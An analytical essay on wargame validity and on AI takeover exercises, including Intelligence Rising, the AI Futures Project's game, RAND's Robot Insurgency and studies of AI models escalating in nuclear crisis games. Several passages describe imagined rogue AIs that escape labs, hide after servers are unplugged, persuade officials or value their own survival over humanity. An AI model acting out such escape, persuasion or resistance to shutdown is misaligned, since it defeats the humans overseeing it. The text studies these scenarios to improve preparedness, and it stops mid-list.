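Even if an honest white cell keeps such a log, its sponsor may want a particular answer. In October 2017 the Military Operations Research Society, an American professional body, asked a working group of seventeen wargamers and analysts what makes a game valid and useful. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the group's report, proposed that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". An obviously bad game does less harm because nobody acts on it.

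Half of the group worked out how they would build a game to deceive a sponsor. They could choose a time period that leaves out the awkward part of the war, put supporters of a concept on the adjudication team, collect data unevenly, or drop inconvenient events from the report. The group also borrowed three risk factors from David Goodstein's book on scientific fraud. In nearly all the cases he described, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce an experiment exactly. The group thought military wargaming had all three risk factors, but that this didn't prove any particular game was deceptive. At least the first and third are probably present in AI takeover games too, since many people who would design one already have strong views about takeover.

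Well-meaning organisers can also produce misleading results. The group noted that reports sometimes present findings as the players' own when they did not come from play. It also said that stakeholders rarely read the full report and prefer the hot wash briefing, which it called "analytically invalid". Anyone who read only the summary of the Millennium Challenge report would have missed the report's admission about the scripted ending.

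The group's remedies include outside peer review, independent monitors during play, an external archive that logs changes, and tests of how much the result depends on doubtful assumptions. These are sensible, but the group drew on experience and imagination and did not count deceptive games, so its list doesn't show how common they are. The group also recommends keeping the game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions to avoid putting the sponsor off, provided that these do not drive the design or the analysis. This advice is risky because the game may need to challenge a preconception, such as a laboratory's assumption that its shutdown procedure works.

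### What the Pentagon does with its records

A good report is of little use to other analysts if they can't find it. In its 2023 review, GAO found that the Pentagon had set up a wargame repository in 2015 but did not require anyone to contribute. Some wargaming officials had never heard of it, and others wrongly believed that nobody maintained it anymore. The armed services also kept game data in separate systems with no regular way of sharing it. Analysts would therefore struggle to notice that three games reached the same conclusion because they all relied on the same doubtful assumption.

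GAO also heard about conflicts of interest. Officials at one military command described a game run by an aerospace contractor and wondered whether the company was using it to promote systems it sold.

The Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations and, by GAO's count, has carried out three. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have each set standards for training or qualifying wargamers, and in 2026 the Naval War College added a two-week introductory course. The seven open recommendations include the ones on sharing data and keeping a common calendar of games. The Pentagon paid for a study of how to manage this information, but as of December 2025 it had not told GAO the outcome.

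### From one game to twenty-four

One game, however well recorded, shows only that something can happen under that game's rules. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran a game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In one run, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast while invading Taiwan, and lost the whole invasion fleet in the first turn. If the team had stopped there, it would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless. In other runs, the Chinese players chose better strategies and did much better.

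The game is set in 2026. Each turn represents three and a half days, and most runs covered about three weeks of fighting. Rules based on past wars and weapons data determined the results of combat. The team also played a base case three times, using what it considered the most likely value of each assumption. China won none of those games, but even if it had a 50% chance of winning each game, it would win none of the three one time in eight.

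In the other 21 runs, the team changed its assumptions. It had identified 25 important ones. If each had just two possible values, playing every combination would take 2²⁵ games, or about 33.5 million. Changing one assumption at a time would take only 25 games beyond the base case, not the 33.5 million that Cancian and colleagues state. Each game would have to be repeated, though, to separate the effect of the assumption from the effect of the players.

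The paper illustrates that problem with two runs that are set up the same except for the competence of Taiwan's army. The players in one run fire their missiles as fast as they can, while the players in the other save theirs. An analyst who looked only at the totals might think the army's competence had changed the rate of fire, but the players' reasons would show that it had not.

In practice, most of the varied runs changed several assumptions at once:

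| Type of run | What changed from the base case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base case (3 runs) | Nothing | Two Chinese defeats, one stalemate leaning against China |
| Pessimistic (17 to 19 runs) | A key US missile cannot hit ships at sea; most runs add at least three other changes | Three Chinese defeats; the rest undecided, three of them leaning towards China |
| Optimistic (2 runs) | Four changes in one run, seven in the other | Two Chinese defeats |
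| Taiwan stands alone (1 run) | No outside help | Chinese victory after ten weeks |
| "Ragnarok" | Japan stays neutral and US bombers are out of action | Chinese victory |

The number of pessimistic runs is uncertain. The authors give it as 19 in one place and 18 in another, but a total of 24 leaves room for only 17. They may have counted the two extreme cases inconsistently. A published list of runs, with the assumptions and result of each, would have settled the number.

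### What held across the Taiwan games

China never won outright in any run where Taiwan resisted, the United States fought and American aircraft could use bases in Japan. Losses were heavy throughout, and the United States lost between 90 and 774 aircraft in the runs where it fought, most of them on the ground.

The finding about Chinese victory needs a large qualification because most of the pessimistic runs were undecided when play stopped. The full ground campaign would have taken months. The project staff judged which side each stalemate favored, and sometimes played extra turns themselves after the outside players had finished.

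China's opening strike also crippled Taiwan's navy and air force in every run, but that isn't a finding, since the designers had worked out the strike's effects in advance. Likewise, a takeover game that always begins with an escaped AI provides no evidence that an AI could escape.

The team handled one important assumption particularly well. During the early runs, it noticed that the outcome depended heavily on whether the JASSM, an American cruise missile, could hit moving ships. It went back to the published evidence, found it unclear, and assumed in all the pessimistic runs that the missile could not. The team made this change after seeing results, but the change had independent support, and it made the test of the main conclusion harder by weakening the side that had been winning.

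It also produced the study's cleanest comparison, three runs in which only the missile changed. China lost one, and the other two were stalemates that leaned against it, compared with two defeats and one stalemate in the base case. A difference of one game in three could easily be chance. The course of the games is better evidence, because in every base-case run the United States used up its roughly 450 specialised anti-ship missiles within a week, and only the JASSM was available in large enough numbers to replace them.

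Repeated play also showed that a change that sounds bad for one side can help it. The base case assumed that about 7 per cent of supersonic missiles would get through ships' defences. In past attacks, however, 34 of 124 missiles had hit ships that were on high alert, so the team tried 25 per cent. Weaker defences helped the United States because China had far more ships exposed, and its invasion fleet sank sooner.

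If a number in the rules is wrong, playing the game 24 times repeats the error each time. Before the Vietnam War, tests suggested that one American air-to-air missile would hit 71 per cent of the time, but in combat it hit only 9 per cent of the time. According to public accounts, the Pentagon's classified games have gone worse for the United States than the CSIS series. Cancian and colleagues suggest that those games may cover only the first few days of a war or exaggerate how fast an invasion can proceed, but outsiders can't check this without the classified rules.

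The CSIS rules also changed slightly during the series of runs. Players with experience in the Pacific pointed out that the US Navy keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea, so the team added them. The correction was fair, but the study's summary states that the same rules applied to every run, and readers can't tell which runs came before the change.

The "Ragnarok" runs may be the most useful because their purpose was to find what would overturn the study's main result. Someone writing a takeover scenario could similarly look for the smallest set of changes that makes the AI fail.

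### Evidence about outcomes or insight into decisions

Wargamers disagree about whether even a series like this can provide evidence about how a war would end. Jon Compton of the Office of the Secretary of Defense argues that it can, if analysts build the rules from data, have experts check them, and get a small group to play repeatedly. Cancian and colleagues followed his approach. The best argument for it is that officials have to make decisions about Taiwan anyway, and explicit rules at least let a critic find a bad number and replace it. Human players also keep the models sensible. Once aircraft ran out of long-range missiles, a computer model might send them to certain destruction, whereas a player would find them another target.

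Peter Perla, who wrote a standard book on wargaming, disagrees with Compton. In *Rolling the Iron Dice* (2019), he, Ewell and colleagues replied that a game can't settle a problem by itself. Perla's paper for the working group explains that games can be "repeated, not replicated". Since players change and learn, ten plays are not ten draws from the same distribution. If the same result keeps appearing, an analyst has to find out whether it reflects the real world or the game's rules. Analysts can still learn which uncertainties matter from a game that ends differently every time. Ed McGrady, another experienced wargamer, goes further and considers games better suited to telling stories than to analysis.

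Perla argues that games can come closer than other methods to predicting how people will react, because players have to act instead of guessing what they would do. That is more optimistic than Downes-Martin's view that a player's choice is weak evidence of what the same person would do in a real crisis.

In another of the working group's papers, John Hanley offers a way to use repeated games without treating them as a poll. He distinguishes a game, such as baseball, from a single play of it. Analysts can combine many plays into a tree, with a branch for each choice and its consequences. They can then look for strategies that do better than the alternatives whatever the opponent does, or for equilibria, where no side could improve its own result by switching strategy. Hanley also lists games that anticipated real events, including one in February 1990 about an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, six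 months before Iraq invaded. But he doesn't list the games that anticipated nothing, so his examples can't show how often games are right.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Cancian and colleagues don't treat their casualty figures as predictions either, and they warn against crediting the game with conclusions that come from the data behind its rules. They also ran 26 separate games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan rather than applying their invasion results to it. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025) describes those games.

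Compton's approach is hard to apply to a whole AI takeover because it needs data. The CSIS team could look up how often missiles had failed in the 1991 Gulf War. Designers of AI exercises, including RAND's, have no such record, so running a complete scenario 24 times would mostly show how their own guesses interact. The approach is more promising for single steps that somebody can measure.

Perla's alternative, the "cycle of research", fits the rest better. In this cycle, which he proposed some thirty years before returning to it in *Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning* (Perla, 2022), games, exercises and analysis work together with history and real operations. In the example of the slow account review, the game would raise the question of how long a review takes. Analysts could then collect the company's actual review times, and the company could run a drill to see whether its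 staff work as fast on a holiday weekend. The next game would use the measured time, and an umpire who wanted to use three days instead would have to explain why.

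## How have AI takeover games been run, and what did they test?

Three groups have published accounts of AI takeover exercises that they ran more than once: the academics who built the game Intelligence Rising, a forecasting non-profit called the AI Futures Project, and RAND, an American research organisation. Each group settled some parts of the takeover before play and left others to the players. The exercises therefore provide evidence only about the parts that could have gone differently.

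### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race between countries and companies to build advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) write in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* that it began in 2018 as unstructured free play. At a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019, the designers added turns, scores and a chart of future inventions. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the Cambridge institutes involved, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that the game aims to let decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions". Gruetzemacher and colleagues more modestly class it as mainly a teaching game, and one of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

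A typical game has four teams. Two play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among the inventions on the chart, which the designers call a technology tree because some inventions must come before others. Teams commit to their choices before seeing anyone else's, and can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator, who is also the referee, then decides what happens.

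Adjudication is semi-rigid. If the Chinese team orders a secret raid on an American company's research, the facilitator considers the two sides' scores for "cyber power" and rolls dice, so even a well-defended company can lose its secrets. Other rulings depend more on the facilitator's view of the world. When the US team tries to nationalise a company, the action must pass extra checks that represent resistance in Congress or the courts. The facilitators later list the difficulty of nationalisation in the West as a recurring trend in their games, but their own rulings helped produce it.

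The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches it rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe. Several teams often reach it on the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and a single unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone.

If each of three systems had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all three were safe would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The rule therefore makes a close race more dangerous than a lone winner before play begins. That may be realistic, but the rule treats the systems' failures as independent. If three companies relied on the same published safety method, their systems might well all be safe or all be unsafe, in which case three would be hardly more dangerous than one.

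No one plays the AI, and a single dice roll decides whether its takeover succeeds. That roll replaces the AI's escape, its search for resources and the human attempt to stop it, so a player who thinks people would simply switch off a misbehaving system can't try to do so in the game.

### What 43 games taught the facilitators

The lessons come from 43 games that three of the designers facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any games, collected the lessons by having each facilitator answer three questions separately before they compared answers.

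The finding that depends least on the rules is that no team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team that was about to deploy it the choice of waiting. Teams went ahead even though many players knew the risks well and had spent the game telling others how important safety was.

The format probably encourages this. Teams have victory conditions and the game ends with the session, so a team that waits may lose its chance to win and never see the benefit of waiting. Some groups did pause development before anyone had reached the top of the tree, and the facilitators recall that those games often went better.

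Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one did not. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and players who had neglected security often discovered on the last turn that their earlier successes had been for nothing.

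Other lessons largely reflect how the game was designed. The designers built it so that companies "will race ahead" and create problems for governments unless the governments act early, and they then report that companies outpaced governments in most games. The players contributed to this result, since they could have acted early and mostly didn't. But a government that gets two policy actions every two years would struggle to keep up in any case.

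The facilitators also became much more worried about a war over AI, and they say that running the game caused this. Downes-Martin's argument that adjudicators are the dominant players in such games applies here, because the facilitators had ruled on the events they were watching, under rules they had helped to write. Their observation that teams playing China took AI safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States has a similar weakness. Most of the players came from Europe and the United States, so it may reflect only how they imagine China.

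Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit most of this. They write that by both designing and running the game they were "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions", and that their reflections are not independent because they regularly exchanged experiences. All five of their conference games took place at effective altruism meetings, where concern about AI risk is unusually high. They would like other teams, including some in other parts of the world, to build their own games and compare the lessons, which would help more than a forty-fourth game with the same facilitators.

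News coverage has been less careful. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* said the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. But the project is a teaching game whose rules make races dangerous, so repeated play can't validate that alarm.

Real events have tested one part of the game, its technology tree. The designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would take rapid change seriously. By 2024 they had found, to their chagrin, that the faster pace was closer to the truth. This is good evidence about the technology tree, but it didn't come from playing the game.

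### The AI Futures Project's exercise

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, somebody plays the AI. The project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. The project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players. It starts in the scenario's version of April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy.

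The AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI in one game and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. About a dozen people sat around a table, including players in the roles of US President and chief of staff and a man who represented the whole AI safety community. Each round lasted half an hour and covered a few months. Adler began by rolling dice to determine his character's values, and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to. Its abilities then grew at the pace that *AI 2027* forecasts.

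Rolling for the AI's aims improves on a written scenario, whose author can make the AI as hostile as the plot requires. In this exercise, the AI sometimes turns out to follow human intentions. But someone still has to decide how many of the possible rolls produce a dangerous AI, just as the designer of a rigid game chooses the odds in a table. Most games will be about takeover if five rolls in six produce a dangerous AI, but not if only one in six does.

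A facilitator from the project guides play. The project's description of the exercise doesn't explain how the facilitator decides whether a hack succeeds or whether a president believes the AI, so an outsider can't tell how much of a result comes from the facilitator's judgment (free adjudication).

### How games with a player for the AI ended

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, recounts a game in Washington based on *AI 2027*. The AI openly went rogue, which gave the players as clear a warning as they could hope for. They shut AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would beat them, "whether by social engineering, or hacking, or something we'd never even think of".

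The last part of that sentence saves the AI by assumption, as "the AI would find another way" did. Nobody had to specify how a program on a few computers would earn money or find more computing power after the world had unplugged its servers. The players may have been right about what a superintelligence could do, but they agreed on this outcome instead of playing it out. The facilitator could have recorded the position as "servers off, one AI at large" and run another session from there, as Rubel recommends for games that run out of time.

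The length of a turn, rather than the players' decisions, may have caused the slow shutdown. If rounds in that game were as long as in Adler's, any action that took a full round would have taken a few months. The slow shutdown looks like a firmer result because it concerns people and machines that exist today, but anyone citing the delay as evidence should first find out what caused it.

Humans can also win. One participant played two variants of the exercise and saw an easy win for each side. The humans won in a variant based on *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the project thinks should happen. Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. In the game, the US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected the real one to be, and it led an international agreement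 to pause.

In the other variant, China's government was the worried and competent one. It had less computing power and international influence than the United States. Even its economic partners were afraid to support its proposal, and it had little to offer an American government that did not care about the risk.

The contrast suggests that the outcome depends heavily on which government takes the danger seriously, and the organisers set that before play. But each variant was played only once, and the AI's aims or the players' skill could account for some of the difference. The game that the AIs won also began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to negotiate, and China's players may have been too cautious.

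Persuasion also helped the AIs. They gained influence early by advising everyone who held power, and they used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. The same participant was not sure that real AI systems would be so persuasive. If the AIs in the game had been less persuasive, they might have lost that game as well, so the outcome probably depended on the rulings on persuasion. Researchers can at least partly measure how persuasive AI systems are outside the game, for example by testing how often an AI adviser changes an experienced official's mind.

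### From 25 games to a scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues report that about 25 of these exercises informed *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The project's *About Us* page gives the number as "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. More than 100 people gave feedback.

In response to the suspicion that they wrote towards a conclusion, they say they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending". They openly say that they later wrote a second ending because they wanted a more hopeful one. There is no reason to doubt them, but people who share an assumption can arrive at the same ending without aiming for it. If the same 25 games had begun with an AI that was merely a very good programmer, the players might have given the authors quite different material.

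Earlier exercises helped shape the scenario that the current exercise now starts from. The project reports that most runs end with superintelligence. This isn't independent support for the scenario's view that superintelligence would follow soon after a superhuman programmer, because players receive the programmer at the start and, in games like Adler's, the forecast sets the pace.

The project defends its starting point as the last period in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It argues that major governments will consider extreme moves after April 2027. That is a sensible moment for players to take over. But anyone who doubts that such a programmer will be built by then has to accept that premise to play.

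The project says it has run the exercise more than 30 times. In its one-paragraph summary of the results, it reports that cyberattacks occur in every game, China invades Taiwan in some, and a few escalate to a third world war, but it does not say how often the AI took over. Players can publish their own accounts, but at least some games follow the Chatham House Rule, under which they may not reveal who else took part. A list of the runs, with the AI's aims and the outcome of each, would respect that rule and be far more useful than another account of a single game.

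### RAND's Robot Insurgency

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the players cannot make the takeover fail. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs held over two months starting in spring 2025. The exercise is part of a series called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). Over two hours, 10 to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the US President on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

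The game has two scripted turns. In the first, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. The players discuss what to recommend to the President. In the second, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories.

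The agents spread no matter what the players recommended in the first turn, so the exercise tests how officials would respond to a loss of control but doesn't test the scenario itself.

Within those limits, the findings on attribution are the most interesting. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first week could start a confrontation with the country whose cooperation it needed most.

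The players' concern with attribution is less surprising, because the designers had withheld the attacker's identity and asked them to discuss it. The incompatibility between the responses came from the players' own reasoning, and is the finding a government could act on. The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

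Many players thought the United States lacked the means to deal with such an attack. In every run, they wanted to shut down only the machines most at risk, but they did not know which ones those were or whether the government could shut them down. They also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, and many noted that most people with the skills to do so worked for private companies. Every group wanted a private channel to China set up in advance. Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems they were relying on to coordinate.

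The players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

These are mostly lists of what the players wished they had. Smith and colleagues present them as areas for research and investment, but a wish can point to a real gap without showing that filling it would have changed the outcome. By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. The other three groups were mainly analysts from RAND and elsewhere, including nine junior analysts among the twelve people in the third run, so their wishes are weaker evidence than the fourth group's of what a real cabinet would ask for.

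Some players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. The designers had decided how far the AI had already spread in the scenario, and Smith and colleagues link the players' view to that. They don't claim to have shown that such an attack is likely. They say it is unclear how a loss of control would come about, and that they chose to "lean into" the risk because its potential size is often described as very large. By those standards, fixing the AI's spread in advance is not a flaw, since an exercise can test responses to an event without showing that the event is likely.

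RAND plans further runs in which the players may identify the attacker quickly, or in which the country has better-protected infrastructure. These runs would test the wish lists. If players who can name the attacker within an hour still cannot agree on a response, attribution is less of an obstacle than the first four runs suggest.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reached a similar view of preparedness in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). The report describes an exercise in Washington that April, in which participants played US agencies and foreign governments faced with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such a situation. He may well be right, but an auditor with the right clearance could find out more directly by asking each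 agency for its plan.

### What the players could change

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's exercise | RAND's Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays the AI | Nobody | One of the players, with aims set at random | Nobody |
| Who adjudicates | A facilitator, using scores, dice and judgement | A facilitator from the project guides play | Nobody, because the script fixes both turns |
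| Can the takeover fail? | Yes, usually through a dice roll at the end | Yes | No |
| Runs reported | 43 | More than 30 | 4 |
| Published record | Facilitators' joint recollections, helped by forms for 17 games | A short summary, plus some players' own accounts | Issues and proposals drawn from notetakers' records of all four runs |

The number of runs is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. RAND ran the fewest games but had a notetaker in every session, so its analysts can say, for example, that a concern came up in two of four runs. The other two groups haven't published anything that precise about most of their games.

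The exercises also differ in which steps of the takeover players can influence. In Intelligence Rising, players' research choices determine who builds a powerful system and when, but dice rolls decide most of what follows. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the powerful system arrives on the forecast's schedule unless players delay it, and they compete over what it can reach, what it gains and whether people stop it. In RAND's exercise, a capable and hostile AI has already spread when play begins, and players can only discuss the response.

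Some sceptics think that monitoring and shutdowns would stop a rogue AI. Of the three games, only the AI Futures Project's exercise can test that argument, because it is the only one in which the argument could turn out to be right. It also has the least published documentation. None of the games tests whether AI will become capable enough to be a threat, because all three assume that it can.

None of the three accounts mentions a referee from outside the group that designed the exercise. Without changing any rules, each group could invite a skeptic to choose the starting conditions for one run in five and publish those runs separately. If the AI won about as often in those runs, it would be much harder to argue that the designers' beliefs had determined the result.

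### Exercises inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to hold their own exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from October, describes how executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been privately playing through the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They imagine a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might start when a group of AI agents escapes from a company's internal tests, or when someone finds an unexpected use for a model that anyone can buy.

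Much of this planning concerns Washington. According to Curi, the planners assumed before the November midterm elections that the Democrats would do well and then move quickly to shut AI down. The companies are mainly rushing to educate members of Congress, because they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, which would give companies a reason to rehearse the aftermath.

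Like RAND's exercise, these games start after the safeguards have failed. They may prepare a company well to face angry senators, but Curi's report does not cover whether players could have prevented the disaster, who ruled on their actions, or what the companies changed as a result. The companies also have a commercial interest in how politicians respond, so a public summary that covered only the political lessons would deserve some suspicion.

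The companies are preparing for proposals that include a compulsory kill switch for advanced AI. Some members of both parties and some of the industry support it, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. The players in Washington who unplugged the servers ran into the same problem, and RAND's players did not know what the government could shut down. An AI company knows where its models run and who can stop them, so it could replace some of this guesswork with a timed shutdown drill on its own systems.

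## Can anyone play an opponent smarter than the players?

An AI that could take over the world would probably plan, hack or persuade better than anyone in the room, so the person playing it cannot find the moves that only a more capable system would find. If the AI loses the game, the red team may have missed a winning move. The white cell can compensate by granting the red team moves that a smarter AI would have found, but the red team can't lose if the white cell grants every move it requests.

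A failed takeover is stronger evidence that Blue's plan is sound if the red team is good at finding weaknesses. Suppose a sceptic and a scenario's author agree that there is a 50 per cent chance that the plan has a weakness the AI could use. If the red team would find such a weakness only 20 per cent of the time, a failed takeover should lower their estimate to about 44 per cent. If it would find the weakness 80 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. Nobody knows how often people standing in for a superhuman AI would find such a weakness.

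The objection is much weaker when the takeover succeeds in the game. If six people find a workable route in an afternoon, a more capable system could presumably find it too. The result is still good evidence only if the rulings were sound and the blue team defended about as well as the real defenders would.

Military wargamers have a milder version of this problem. A RAND commentary in Defense One (2025) points out that even experts are never the same as the adversary they emulate. But an American officer who plays a Russian general is about as clever as the general.

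### More time, more people and Blue's orders

One remedy is to give Red a week to plan each move and Blue an hour. This represents speed quite well, because an AI that works fifty times as fast as a person does more than a working week of thinking in an hour. But extra time won't help a player who couldn't understand the winning move even with a year to study it.

Extra people stand in for an AI's breadth of knowledge and the many copies of itself it might run. If ten teams searched independently, each with a 20 per cent chance of finding a hole, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If all ten failed, the estimate in the example above would fall from 50 to about 10 per cent. Real teams are less independent because they have read the same papers and share blind spots. Adding teams does not help if no human would think of the winning move.

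The white cell can also let Red read Blue's orders before Red chooses its own. No real AI could predict its opponents perfectly, so this sets an upper limit on what foresight could achieve. If Red still loses, better prediction would not have saved that plan, though it might have led a cleverer player to a different one. If Red wins, the white cell should replay the decisive turn without showing Red the orders, to see how much they mattered. Seeing the orders breaks the usual rule that Red knows only what the AI could plausibly know, so the white cell has to record that it granted this advantage.

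### Capabilities granted in advance

A wargamer can play a submarine commander without knowing how to build a submarine. Similarly, a red team can use a superhuman ability that nobody in the room has, as long as the white cell specifies what the ability does. Before play, the white cell might write: "Red can break into any widely used program. Each break-in takes three days, Red can do this twice, and Blue has a one in four chance of noticing." The author and the sceptic can argue about those numbers before either knows which side the numbers will help. During play, the white cell enforces the limits, so it would refuse Red a third break-in.

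It is usually better to grant Red a capability than an outcome. If Red is given the ability to imitate anyone's voice, the player acting as the minister can still call back on another line. Ruling that Red persuades the minister removes that defence from the game. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes the related argument that, in war, rival militaries respond in ways that limit what even a perfect intelligence could gain. Granting Red an outcome without accounting for the other side's response will therefore tend to exaggerate the AI's power.

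Persuasion is the hardest ability to grant in this way. Red's player has to write the message to the minister and can't write it better than a person could. The white cell could rule that a superhuman message works one time in five, whatever the minister's player thinks, but then a die roll replaces the decision that the game was supposed to study.

A list of grants also cannot include an ability that nobody has imagined. A white cell can strengthen the listed abilities, but a game with ten generous grants tests Blue only against those ten.

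### An AI model in the red seat

The AI Futures Project gives the role to a person, but a white cell could also give it to an AI model. Some common objections to AI players are weaker in a takeover game than in other wargames, because Red is supposed to be a machine and how people interact with it is much of the subject. The Defense One commentary warns that replacing human actors with AI may teach more about how people interact with machines than about the game's subject. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen 2026) objects that language models behave in ways abnormal for people and will break rules to finish a task. These are still good reasons not to let a model play a human role, such as a president.

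In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute tried an AI adversary in a game about the Arctic. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. In each of the five turns, the NATO players had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority. The AI's prompt gave weights to Russia's priorities and institutions and penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. A gamemaster checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

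The AI applied pressure in several ways at once. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested at the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés split between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the argument in public.

The attachés and four outside experts on Russia also found the AI too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate risk. Wolfe partly blames the prompt, which penalised escalation and didn't describe Putin's personality. The AI also made factual mistakes that the gamemaster missed. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas that Russia does not sell to Poland, and it based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime treaty that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, does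 not provide for one.

The experts' most important complaint for takeover games is that the AI's Russia ran without friction, while the real one suffers from supply bottlenecks, corruption and bad information passed up the chain of command. If an AI player plans a takeover in which every payment clears and every server has the right chips, takeover will look too easy, so the white cell has to add friction.

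Wolfe thinks the AI forced the kind of realistic dilemmas that a human red team would produce. But no human red team played the same crisis, so we can't tell which would have done better. The players also didn't face an opponent smarter than themselves. The model was well behind the best available even then, and an attaché corrected it on the law.

### What the nuclear games measured

Researchers have also let AI models play both sides of nuclear crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games among three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.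 The games lasted 329 turns in total, and Payne's summary for King's College London notes that no model used any of the eight options for conceding or backing down.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result in a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. In the first version, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war, but they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the researchers gave one side, Red, additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

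League and Dawson therefore suspect that escalation comes more from a game's objectives than from the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, had blamed training text that contains a lot of deterrence theory and little about de-escalation. League and Dawson don't claim to have settled the question, because they played each version only a few times and let players write their own moves, whereas Payne gave them a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying the goals and the type of move separately.

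Until someone does that, a takeover game with an AI player needs to separate motive from ability. If the white cell tells the model to seize power and it tries, the game provides no evidence that an AI would want to, though it can still provide evidence about whether the attempt would work.

Small changes to the set-up can alter an AI player's behaviour a great deal:

- In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 won every match without a deadline and a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one.
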